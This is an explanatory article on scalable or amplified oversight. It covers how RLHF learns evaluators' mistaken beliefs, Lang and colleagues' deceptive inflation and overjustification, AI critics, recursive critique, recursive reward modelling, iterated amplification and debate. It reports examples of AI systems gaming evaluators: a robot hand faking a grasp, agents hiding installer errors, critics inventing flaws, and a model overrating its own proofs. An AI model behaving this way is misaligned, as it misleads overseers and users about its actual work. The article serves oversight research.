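# Amplified oversight and learning from inaccurate feedback: improving human evaluators or modelling their errors

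## What an AI learns from a mistaken evaluator

Developers train many AI systems partly on human judgements. People compare the system's outputs, and training makes the system more likely to produce the kind they preferred. This works well where people can tell good work from bad. Where the work is long, technical or partly out of sight, people make mistakes, and the system is trained on those mistakes too. Researchers have proposed two broad remedies. In amplified oversight, often called "scalable oversight", other AI systems help the evaluator (the person whose feedback trains or checks the AI) judge more accurately. Error modelling describes the mistakes an unaided evaluator makes and corrects for them when interpreting the feedback.

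In an early example of this problem, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to grasp objects by having evaluators watch short videos of its attempts and choose the better ones. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot learned to hold its hand in front of the object, blocking the camera's view, which looked like a grasp on the video even though the hand held nothing. The evaluators approved because they had trouble judging depth on a flat screen. Since the training signal was their approval, the robot was rewarded for appearing to grasp the object just as it would have been for actually grasping it. The researchers addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

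### From choices to a training signal

The robot was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, also from 2017, gives the standard account of the method, which has three parts.

1. The agent acts, and the software cuts pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, from its behaviour. An evaluator marks one clip as better, marks the two as equally good, or declines to compare them.
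2. The researchers fit a neural network, the reward model, to the choices collected so far. It takes in a piece of behaviour and returns a number, and the fitting adjusts it until the higher numbers go to the clips that evaluators chose.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so as to raise the reward model's score.

The parts run at the same time. As the policy changes, the agent produces new behaviour, the evaluator sees some of it, and the evaluator's new choices refine the reward model.

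A reward model reduces the amount of human feedback that training requires. Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. With 700 comparisons, their agents performed nearly as well on a set of simulated robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward. A simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took an evaluator less than an hour, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of experience. The reward model therefore takes the evaluator's place for nearly all of the agent's training. If the evaluator makes a consistent mistake, the model extends it to behaviour that no person saw.

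Turning choices into numbers requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that the probability of preferring behaviour x to behaviour y depends on the difference in their value:

P(x preferred to y) = σ(β · [V(x) − V(y)]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here V is the value the evaluator places on a behaviour, and β is a positive number that sets how reliably the evaluator chooses the behaviour with the higher V. The sigmoid function, σ, converts any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Two behaviours with equal V are each chosen half the time. If β times the difference in V is 1, the higher-valued behaviour is chosen about 73% of the time, and if it is 3, about 95%. This is the Bradley–Terry model from statistics, and AI researchers call people who choose this way "Boltzmann-rational".

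The formula can also be used to infer values from choices. If x wins 95% of the time, β times the difference in value is about 3. With enough comparisons, one can recover every difference, and hence every value up to a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) start from this result in *When Your AIs Deceive You* and point out that it depends on the evaluator seeing everything that happened.

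### Why more data cures some errors and leaves others alone

The choice formula already allows for mistakes, since it gives the worse behaviour some chance of being chosen. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator answers uniformly at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the right answer is. The predicted probability then becomes 0.9 times the sigmoid plus 0.05, so a clip with a 98% chance of being chosen under the sigmoid alone now has about a 93% chance.

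Random error of this sort makes feedback less informative without systematically favouring particular answers. The slips move every rate towards 50% by a known amount, and collecting more comparisons gives a more precise estimate of the rate, though it raises the cost of labelling. After a thousand comparisons, an observed rate of 93% is unlikely to be off by more than a couple of percentage points, and one can correct for the slips and calculate the difference in value.

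A systematic error is a mistake that recurs in the same direction. The people evaluating the robot mistook a hand in front of a ball for a hand around it because of the camera angle. The same angle would mislead them again on the next clip of the trick, and would mislead the next evaluator too. Ten thousand more comparisons would only have measured the same wrong preference more precisely, and hiring more people does not help if they all look through the same camera. The 10% allowance does not correct the error either, because it assumes that mistakes are equally likely in both directions.

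### True value and apparent value

To say exactly what RLHF learns in such a case, it helps to separate what happened, what the evaluator believes happened, and what the evaluator cares about. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, do this with lists of features, meaning the high-level properties of a behaviour that matter to the evaluator ("the ball is in the hand", "the proof is correct"). In a simplified version of their notation:

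- f(x) lists the features that behaviour x really has, each with a number for how strongly it is present.
- b(o) lists the features the evaluator believes are present after seeing the observation o, which may be a video, a log or a finished answer.
- r lists the value the evaluator places on each feature.

The true value of a behaviour is f(x)·r, the sum of each feature's strength times its value. Its apparent value is b(o)·r, the same sum with the evaluator's beliefs about the features in place of the real ones. Both use the same r. An evaluator fooled by the robot hand has good values and wants the ball grasped. The only error is an entry in b that is 1 where the entry in f is 0.

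The two lists can differ even when nothing is hidden. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted mathematical proof, which an evaluator can read in full without being competent to judge whether it is correct. So "partial observability", the technical term for an evaluator who cannot see everything, covers only part of the problem. The notation assumes that value is a weighted sum of features. People's values may well be more complicated, and Lang and Forré list non-linear models as future work.

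In an example adapted from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs software on a user's computer, and the evaluator sees only the log. There are two features, "working install" and "failed install", to which r assigns the values 10 and −10. The agent can suppress the installer's error messages, so that a failed install leaves a clean log, just as a successful one does. An evaluator who sees a clean log believes "working install" with weight 0.8 and "failed install" with weight 0.2. The apparent value of a clean log is therefore 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. The agent can also leave the computer alone and report that it did so, which has neither feature and is worth 0.

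| Behaviour | What it really has, f | What the evaluator believes, b | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working install, clean log | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 10 | 6 |
| Failed install, error shown | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | −10 | −10 |
| Failed install, error hidden | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.2) | −10 | 6 |
| No attempt, reported as such | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose the evaluator compares a hidden failure with an honest report that the agent left the computer alone. Someone who knew the facts would compare −10 with 0 and, with β at 0.5, choose the hidden failure less than 1% of the time. The evaluator instead compares 6 with 0 and chooses the hidden failure about 95% of the time. An RLHF algorithm treats the 95% as accurate, inverts the choice formula, and infers that hiding the failure is worth 6 points more than leaving the computer alone.

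Lang and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If evaluators choose according to their beliefs, and the algorithm assumes that they saw everything, then with unlimited data RLHF assigns each behaviour its apparent value, up to a constant. It therefore ranks the policy with the highest average apparent value as best. Direct preference optimisation is a popular variant that trains on choices without a separate reward model. It has the same problem because it also fits the evaluators' choices.

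They add that real people do not make Boltzmann-rational choices, and that assuming they do is optimistic. The evaluator in their model has a definite belief and acts on it consistently. Difficulties in practice could be at least as bad as those in the model.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator's errors do damage when they vary with what the agent does, because the agent can then gain by changing the error. If the evaluator overrated all behaviours by the same 5 points, the differences between them would stay correct, and so would the agent's choices. The agent can change the error in two directions, and Lang and colleagues define a failure for each.

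They define two errors for a behaviour. The overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, and the underestimation error is the amount by which its apparent value falls short. Either error is zero if there is no gap in that direction. In the install example, a hidden failure has an overestimation error of 16, and a working install with a clean log has an underestimation error of 4. A policy's two errors are the averages of these over everything it does.

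A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its apparent value are both higher than those of a reference policy. Suppose the computer lacks a component the software needs, so no install can work. The best policy is to leave the computer alone, which has a value of 0. Running the installer with errors suppressed has a true value of −10 but an apparent value of 6, so RLHF would select it. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive under a definition of deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. The definition does not require intent, so it can also apply to the robot hand.

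Overjustification is less intuitive. A policy shows it, relative to a reference policy, if it has both a lower average underestimation error and a lower true value. Suppose the agent is again on a computer where the install can work, and may attach a long test transcript proving that it did. Reading the transcript takes 3 points' worth of the evaluator's time, so the true value drops from 10 to 7. But the apparent value rises from 6 to 7, because the evaluator no longer doubts that the install worked, and RLHF therefore selects the policy that attaches the transcript. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an advisor and spends all of it on a detailed account of last week's work. The advisor is better informed, but the student is worse off because they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

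This is the milder of the two failures in the example, since the user at least gets working software, but this kind of failure isn't always mild. In the original version of the install problem, the agent installs graphics drivers and then may try to install CUDA, a programming toolkit that depends on them. A successful CUDA install always leaves a message in the log, so a log that doesn't mention CUDA means the agent either skipped the step or failed and hid the failure. Installing the drivers alone scores 1. A failed CUDA install subtracts 5, and hiding the failure may subtract a further c if the user objects to the hiding itself. Let p be the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA. A hidden failure then appears to be worth 1 − p(5 + c), while a visible failure scores −4, so hiding looks better whenever p is less than 5 / (5 + c).

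If c is zero, that holds for any evaluator who is less than certain. If c is 5, hiding becomes unprofitable only when the evaluator's suspicion exceeds one half. The same example shows why making evaluators more suspicious is not enough. Suppose the CUDA install is so unlikely to work that the agent should skip it. Skipping it leaves a silent log, which a suspicious evaluator marks down as a hidden failure. Above the threshold, RLHF therefore selects a policy that attempts the install anyway with full logging. This is overjustification, and it happens because the distrustful evaluator rates a visible failure above a silent log.

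In a second example of theirs, the agent installs Python, worth 1, and may then install the NumPy library, which brings the total to 6 if it works and to 0 if it fails. By default the log records only errors, so a silent log means either that NumPy installed without trouble or that the agent never tried. The agent can also switch on verbose logging, which proves success but annoys the user. Suppose the best choice is a quiet install, with the default logging. If the evaluator assumes that a silent log means success, they score a skipped install as a successful one, and RLHF selects a policy that skips it. If the evaluator is sceptical enough of silent logs, RLHF selects a policy that installs NumPy with verbose logging. When the install succeeds 90% of the time and verbose logging lowers the total by 1, RLHF selects skipping if the evaluator puts the probability that a silent log means a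 successful install above 0.7, and verbose logging if they put it below. RLHF never selects the quiet install, however much the evaluator trusts a silent log, because it looks the same as skipping when it works and worse when it fails.

Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training agents on the choices of a simulated evaluator. In the CUDA example the behaviour switched at exactly the predicted threshold, and in the NumPy example it did so in all but four cases. These are toy problems with a handful of states, so the agreement confirms the algebra but is little evidence of how often the failures arise in practice. Evidence on their frequency comes from later experiments, some with human evaluators, in which training or time pressure produced misleading behaviour in language models.

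Their main theorem concerns two policies. The first has the highest possible apparent value but not the highest true value, and the second has the highest true value but not the highest apparent value. Relative to the second, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

For any policy, apparent value minus true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The policy that RLHF selects has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so this difference is larger for the selected policy. It must therefore have higher overestimation or lower underestimation than the best policy. Higher overestimation together with a higher apparent value is called deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation together with a lower true value is called overjustification.

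The theorem assumes deterministic observations, in which a given behaviour always produces the same observation. Install logs fit this reasonably well. They can still be ambiguous, because two different behaviours can leave the same log. Determinism allows RLHF to recover apparent value exactly. If one behaviour could produce different logs, the choice rates would be averages over several sigmoids, which do not in general correspond to any single difference in value.

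The result applies broadly because it rests on few assumptions about what the evaluator believes, but it is also fairly weak. It gives the direction in which a policy goes wrong but not the size of the loss, which could be trivial or enormous. It also concerns the policy that RLHF would reach with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and a real training run stops well short of that.

If the agent started hiding every failure, a clean log would soon stop being good evidence, and an evaluator who noticed should lower the weight of 0.8. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between average apparent value and average true value closes completely if the evaluator knows the agent's exact policy and reasons flawlessly about its environment. They reasonably call this case unrealistic, since an evaluator with that knowledge would hardly need the log.

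### Two places to intervene

The gap in capability between an AI and its evaluator is likely to grow. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to become harder as this gap widens. For sufficiently powerful systems, they do not plan to rely on human overseers alone, and they make amplified oversight part of their first line of defence. This is urgent now because models are improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research while their abilities become harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November for the evaluation organisation METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

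In the notation above, the fault is in b. Amplified oversight, one of the two remedies, moves b towards f. The white lines in the robot scene did this slightly, without any AI. For the install, an assistant might inspect the computer and point out that the software does not run. The evaluator's belief about the hidden failure then goes from (0.8, 0.2) to (0, 1), the failure's score falls from 6 to −10, and RLHF learns the right value with no change to the algorithm.

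Error modelling leaves b unchanged and gives the learning algorithm a description of it. Lang and Forré interpret the robot hand example this way. If we know that the evaluator believed the hand had closed around the ball, their approval is good evidence about grasping, and the algorithm should credit it to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the ball. Likewise, an algorithm given the weights 0.8 and 0.2 can treat the 6 as an evaluation of a mixture of success and failure, and may be able to infer r from such evaluations.

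Lang and Forré contrast work that tries to increase the evaluator's capabilities through AI assistance with their own, which tries to learn from evaluators who may lack those capabilities. On their reading, which they admit is coarse, amplified oversight aims to make b equal to f for every behaviour, so that the evaluator's feedback can be taken literally. Classical RLHF takes the feedback literally whether or not b equals f.

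Either remedy can fail in the install example. If the assistant overlooks the suppressed error, the evaluator's score stays at 6 and training proceeds as before. If the error model sets the evaluator's trust in a clean log at 0.5 when it is really 0.8, the AI will infer the wrong values from usable feedback.

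## Improving the overseer with critics and smaller tasks

Shah and colleagues' target for amplified oversight is feedback on each output as good as the evaluator would give if they understood all of the AI's reasons for producing it and could reflect without limit on the right decision. Understanding the reasons would bring b, what the evaluator believes about the output, close to f, what the output is really like. Unlimited reflection would let evaluators work out how much each feature matters to them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) trace the recent name "amplified oversight" to Shah and colleagues and explain that the older name, "scalable oversight", can also mean checking a very large number of outputs.

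Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes legal contracts. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check that a contract of several thousand pages does what the client wanted, and training requires many such checks. A second AI, trained to find flaws in contracts, could point to a few lines. A lawyer could then quickly judge whether those lines go against the client's intentions, without searching the whole contract.

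### Why help might be enough

Checking work is often easier than producing it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly base their research programme at DeepMind on this assumption. They compare it to finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Known methods can take exponentially long to find such a route, but anyone can check a proposed one by following it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) apply the same idea to checking itself, since verifying a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. For example, a lawyer may be able to check an objection to a contract even if they cannot check the whole contract.

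An AI critic can also improve along with the AI it helps people check, whereas an unaided person gets no better at checking when the model is larger. Saunders and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained the same models to write summaries and to criticise them. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they were still generally better at criticising their own.

Some proponents of amplified oversight also doubt that modelling evaluators' errors can work. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) argue that inferring what people would prefer without cognitive limits requires an extremely complex model of human thinking, and that data could not show which model is right because nobody observes people's true preferences. Under amplified oversight, the evaluator instead answers an easier question and the AI learns from the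 answer.

Checking an output is not always easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues mention yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer "yes" can take as much work as answering the question. They suggest that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. Critics are also better at exposing bad outputs than at certifying good ones. If a critic points to a real flaw, the lawyer knows that the contract is defective, but if it finds none, how much the lawyer learns depends on how thorough the critic is.

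### Training a critic

Saunders and colleagues trained their critics to imitate critiques that people had written. In one example, a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the story takes place in a video game. Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critic of computer code, in four main steps.

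1. Contractors edit code that a model has written, insert a subtle bug, and describe the bug as if they had found it in a review. They try to choose bugs that an existing critic misses in at least one of three attempts.
2. The critic writes several critiques of the altered code.
3. The contractors rate these critiques, noting whether each one catches the inserted bug and whether it raises trivial or imaginary problems.
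4. The researchers fit a reward model to the overall ratings and train the critic to score well on it.

The first step is to insert bugs because a person who needs help finding bugs will also struggle to tell whether a critique has missed one, unless they already know what was there to find. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse, which McAleese and colleagues attribute to contractors agreeing less about which critiques were good. The drawback is that most of the training examples contain bugs that people invented, which differ from the mistakes models make on their own.

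In one example, a programmer asks for a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether a file's path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT's critique is that a folder with a similar name could pass the check. An evaluator who missed the problem when reading the code can confirm it in a minute by imagining a folder called "/safedir-old".

Critics also invent flaws. A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include one that doesn't exist. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable. Their software generates many critiques of the same code, scores each with a reward model, adds a bonus for each passage the critique criticises, and selects the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus produces more complete critiques with more spurious complaints. The researchers do not know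 which setting would produce the best AI after training, and they describe the remaining rate of invented bugs as quite high.

Invented flaws do more harm when they are consistent than when they are random. If they are random and the evaluator rejects most of them, they mainly waste time. But McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce new consistent biases while removing some human ones. Suppose a critic always objects to a good but unfamiliar programming library, and evaluators defer to the critic. The evaluators will then underrate code that uses the library, and training will steer the AI away from using it.

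Training can even reward invention. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how this happened with a verifier of mathematical proofs at the Chinese company DeepSeek. The verifier lists the problems in a proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward was

1 − |s′ − s|

where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the score that an expert gave. Suppose the expert gives a proof 0.5 because of a missing case. A verifier that finds the missing case and answers 0.5 earns a reward of 1. So does a verifier that answers 0.5 because of a gap that isn't there.

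To fix this, Shao and colleagues trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether the problems the verifier reports exist and justify its score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark, so an analysis marked 0 gets no reward, however accurate its score. The average mark rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held out from training, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. This rise may overstate the improvement, because the verifier was trained to get high marks from the same meta-verifier.

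With this check in place, the verifier could help produce its own training data. For each new proof, the system generates many analyses and uses a vote among several meta-verifications to check each analysis that reports a problem. If enough of the analyses giving the lowest score are upheld, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a legitimate problem, the proof gets a 1. The system sends the remaining proofs to experts or discards them. This procedure replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues found that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

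Repeated analysis also gives more reason to trust a proof in which the critic finds no flaws. The proofs that fully solved competition problems each passed 64 separate analyses. But 64 analyses by one model give little protection against a mistake that the model always overlooks. Experts judged that the finished system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that AI critics can teach an AI real skills in a field with strict standards of correctness. It is weaker evidence about contracts, where experts may disagree over what counts as a flaw.

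A capable model can still be a poor critic of its own work. When Shao and colleagues asked their proof-writing model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. They had to reward honest self-assessment explicitly. *Critique-Coder* (2025) reports a similar limit in a small coding model trained to critique. The model wrote ten solutions to each problem and 64 critiques of each solution, and the researchers picked the solution with the largest number of approving critiques, but this did not improve the results. The training had helped the model reason before it answered, but the model could not reliably judge a finished answer without the reasoning behind it.

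### Critiques of critiques

Sometimes the evaluator cannot judge the critique either. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, propose that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the original answer, and that this remains true at each further level. A first-level critic reads two answers to a question, compares their reasoning and gives its own answer. A second-level critic reads the two answers and two first-level critiques, and so on. A critic may reject all the earlier answers and critiques, whereas in debate two AIs compete to win over the evaluator.

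They first tried this with people in every role, using 32 graduates who worked on sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. The table gives the results for mathematics questions from China's university entrance examination. A third-level critique is based on two answers, two critiques and two critiques of critiques, so it takes about seven times the work of one answer. The last column therefore shows the results when several people's votes are pooled at each lower level to make the total effort equal.

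| Task | Average accuracy | Accuracy at equal effort |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 66.3% | 85.9% |
| Critique two answers | 82.5% | 88.3% |
| Critique two critiques | 90.6% | 91.2% |
| Critique two second-level critiques | 93.8% | 93.8% |

Most of the apparent gain from third-level critics comes from the extra work. They beat single answers by 27 percentage points, but they beat a vote among seven answers by only 8. They beat pooled second-level critiques by less than three points, or under two questions out of 64. Scores on a reading test in English started lower but also rose, from 49% for single answers to 57% for the vote among seven and 67% for third-level critics.

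The third level was less useful when AI models wrote everything below it. People judged the output of two sizes of the Qwen model on harder mathematics questions and on an English test, and their accuracy fell from the second level to the third in three of the four combinations. On mathematics with the larger model, for example, it fell from 70% to 66%. When models filled every role, the chain often failed to improve on the first answers. Results were worst when both inputs to a critic were wrong. In those cases, the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 found the right answer 14% of the time at the first level, 5% at the second and 3% at the third. These models are small and old by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's critics. The pattern still makes sense, because a critic that mostly compares the two positions it is given learns little from the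 comparison when both contain the same mistake.

### Recursive reward modelling

A chain of critiques follows only one disputed point in a task. Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, instead divides up the evaluation. The user first trains an agent, A₁, by ordinary reward modelling on a task that they can judge unaided. A₁ then helps them evaluate A₂ on a harder task, and in general Aₖ₋₁ helps them evaluate Aₖ. The helping agent may summarise data, supply background information or solve a smaller problem that the user has set.

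If the final task is to write a fantasy novel, reading every draft in full to give feedback would take far too long. Helper agents could instead summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs, so they could train agents to do them. The user then scores each novel using the helpers' reports. McAleese and colleagues describe a critic like theirs as only the first step of such a process, and they do not know when a further step would be worth adding.

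Leike and colleagues use logic to explain why extra levels might extend the user's reach. In ordinary reward modelling, the agent searches for an x that passes the user's test φ, which corresponds to the formula ∃x φ(x), "there is an x such that φ(x)". With one level of help the formula becomes

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

In the contract example, this means that there is a contract x that the lawyer still accepts after hearing any objection y. The lawyer doesn't have to consider every objection, because the helper looks for the most damaging one. Each further level adds another quantifier, and formulas with enough alternating quantifiers can express nearly every statement that mathematicians care about. However, the comparison assumes ideal players. The lawyer can conclude that there are no damaging objections only if the helper would have found any that existed.

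The method also needs helpers that together cover every aspect of the result. Leike and colleagues point out that if no helper reports on some aspect, the new agent may optimise it in an arbitrary direction. For example, if the novel's helpers cover plot, grammar, characters and prose but none checks for plagiarism, a copied chapter with good prose would score well. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a way to divide the evaluation and another criticise it for omissions, which helps as long as the second agent notices what the first forgot.

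Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate. If A₁ slightly favours florid prose, A₂ learns from feedback with that bias and may pass on a stronger version when it helps to train A₃. The researchers hope that ensembles of agents, or agents trained to look for such mistakes, could shrink the errors at each step. If the errors stay bounded, one could argue by induction that the whole series is sound, starting with A₁ and showing that each sound agent yields another. The user cannot easily check this, since their share of the evaluation shrinks as k grows.

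### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification uses models to help a person produce answers rather than judge them. A person, H, answers a question with several copies of a model, X, as assistants, and X then learns to give the same answer alone. Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the team of the person and the copies. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version that consists only of repeatedly training a model to imitate its own amplified version.

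1. Draw a question Q.
2. H thinks of a smaller question that would help with Q, and a copy of X answers it. Repeat this a fixed number of times.
3. H uses the smaller answers to answer Q.
4. Train X to give H's answer to Q directly, without the intermediate steps.
5. Return to step 1 with the improved X.

One task that Christiano and colleagues used can be restated as a parcel game. Six people each pass a parcel to a fixed neighbour: Ann to Cleo, Cleo to Eve, Eve to Dev, Dev to Ben, Ben to Finn, and Finn to Ann. The question is who holds the parcel after a given number of passes. H can look up one person's neighbour at a time and will take only three steps per question.

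In **round one**, X answers at random, so H works alone. To find who has the parcel two passes after Ann, H looks up Ann's neighbour (Cleo), then Cleo's neighbour (Eve), and answers "Eve". H answers many questions about two or three passes this way, and X learns to answer them in one step.

In round two, H has to say who holds the parcel four passes after Ann. H asks one copy of X who has it two passes after Ann, and the copy answers "Eve". H then asks another copy who has it two passes after Eve, gets "Ben", and gives that as the answer. After training on such examples, X can answer questions about four to seven passes directly.

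Each round doubles X's range, so five rounds are enough for 63 passes, even though H never takes more than three steps to answer a question. In the real experiments the rounds overlapped, and a second model learned to imitate H so that H was needed less often. On five puzzles of this kind, the method learned almost as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers. It consulted H between 6,000 and 24,000 times per puzzle, while ordinary training required tens of millions of correct answers.

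The example also shows how errors can compound. To be right about four passes, H needs two right answers about two passes. If X is right 99% of the time about two passes and its mistakes are independent, H will be right about 98% of the time about four. If X copies H perfectly and nothing else corrects the mistakes, accuracy falls to 96% at eight passes, 92% at sixteen and 85% at thirty-two. Christiano and colleagues observed a slight loss at each level, but it did not stop the model from learning the puzzles. These puzzles have exact answers and an exact rule for splitting them, so accuracy could well fall more at each level on real tasks.

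In these experiments, H was a short program that already contained the right way to split each puzzle. Christiano and colleagues say that their results do not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. Jain and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers had not yet evaluated either iterated amplification or recursive reward modelling on realistic tasks. Critique has a much better record, partly because it requires less of the evaluator.

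Christiano and colleagues sketch a realistic case, a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. H might ask which design serves more people, what each would cost, and what could go wrong. Copies of X could split these questions further, for example into construction and maintenance costs. Someone must then decide how much extra cost a better service is worth. That decision expresses the person's values, r, and X is supposed to learn them from the way H combines the answers. X would also learn any systematic error in how H combines them.

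### Tasks that do not split and reasons without words

Iterated amplification makes progress only if the human H and several copies of the model X do better together than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues say that even a 10% improvement provides a useful training signal. They concede that solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole, but say the team may work slowly because X later learns to answer without it. That reply doesn't help with a task for which no set of smaller answers improves on a single overall judgement, because X would have nothing better than itself to imitate.

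The contract shows why some tasks are hard to split. Suppose that a definition on page 12 and a payment clause on page 2,300 are each harmless alone but together let the supplier charge twice. Helpers who each check one section will all correctly report that their section is fine. H would have to ask about this specific pair of clauses, and anyone who knew to do that would already have partly found the flaw. A critic that reads the whole contract could point to both pages, and the lawyer could then check them quickly. But most of the evidence for critics comes from more compact problems. McAleese and colleagues tested theirs on short pieces of code and did not investigate bugs spread across many lines.

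All three methods depend on someone putting the relevant considerations into words. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that an AI may act on statistical patterns in a huge dataset, or on concepts learned from experience that have no short description in ordinary language. They compare judging such a system to rating a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. A move can be excellent for reasons nobody can state briefly, and a contract clause could be bad for reasons that are just as hard to state. The target they set includes these reasons, but they do not say how an evaluator could take them into account.

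Saunders and colleagues found signs of this gap when they compared how well their models could tell good answers from flawed ones with how well the models could write critiques identifying the flaws. If a model can detect that an answer is flawed but can't explain the flaw in a critique, the evaluator never gets that information. They found no clear trend of critiques catching up as models grew, and concluded that even their large models probably had relevant knowledge that the critiques left out. Critics have become far better since that work in 2022, but this narrows the gap only if their ability to explain flaws improves faster than their ability to detect them.

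## Improving the overseer by debate

An evaluator who cannot find a flaw without help may also be unable to tell a real objection from an invented one. In debate, a second AI contests what the first one says. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), as a game between two AI debaters with a human judge.

1. Both debaters receive a question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
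2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training adjusts each debater to win more often.

Debate is zero-sum, so neither debater gains by covering for the other's mistakes. The two can be copies of the same model, which keeps them evenly matched. People don't have to judge every debate, because a reward model trained on their verdicts can judge most of them. After training, developers can use the model's answers without holding a debate.

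The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Where that holds, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues think the claim has to be tested empirically in each setting.

### One path through the tree

The agent in the first section hid a failed install. The log shows no errors, and the evaluator assigns a probability of 0.8 to the install having worked. Suppose two copies of the model, both able to inspect the computer, debate whether it did. The defender says the install worked, while the challenger says it failed and that the log is clean only because the installer ran with its error messages switched off. That alone may not persuade the judge, since people also switch off error messages for innocent reasons. The defender replies that all the program's files are in place. The challenger objects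 that the program can't start without a certain library (a file of shared code), which is missing. The defender insists that the library is there, but the judge opens the folder and finds that it isn't.

The hidden failure now gets its true score of −10, and the judge only had to look in one folder.

The challenger could instead have pointed to a full disk or an outdated operating system, and the defender would have had replies to each. All the possible exchanges form a tree, and the judge sees only one path through it. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching two professionals play Go. An amateur who cannot evaluate the moves can still count the final score, and the winner is probably the better player. Similarly, the defender chose its replies to win, so if it lost, its other replies would probably have lost too. But this inference depends on the players' skill. If the challenger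 had overlooked the library, the defender might have won with a false answer.

A single path is enough only under strict rules. A debater that abandons its line of argument loses. In the paper's example, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. If the first switches to Hawaii, it has conceded that Bali beats Alaska. A debater also loses if its opponent refutes any one of its statements, however good the others were. Judges may find this rule hard to apply when one of the other statements was persuasive. The evidence must also be genuine. Debating whether a coin landed heads is pointless if nobody shows the coin, and the install debate works only because the defender cannot fake the contents of the folder.

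### What a limited judge could decide

With one helper, recursive reward modelling had the form ∃x ∀y φ(x, y). Each further turn of a debate adds another quantifier:

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

Here q is the question and H is the judge's verdict. The defender can win if it has an opening statement x₁ such that, whatever the challenger says in x₂, the defender has a reply x₃, and so on until the judge accepts.

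To find out how much debate helps a judge, Irving and colleagues replace the person with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If this judge sees one answer and no debate, it can settle questions in the class NP, where a correct "yes" has a quickly checkable proof. With perfect debaters and a polynomial number of turns, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long.

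For example, suppose the defender claims there are 78,499 prime numbers below one million, when the true count is 78,498. It must say how many lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. The two counts have to add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong. The challenger picks a half with a wrong count, the defender splits that half the same way, and after 20 splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge has to check 20 additions and whether one number is prime.

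The judge does not need to read the whole debate. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the number of bits a judge must inspect grows logarithmically with the question's length, so doubling the length adds only a fixed number of bits.

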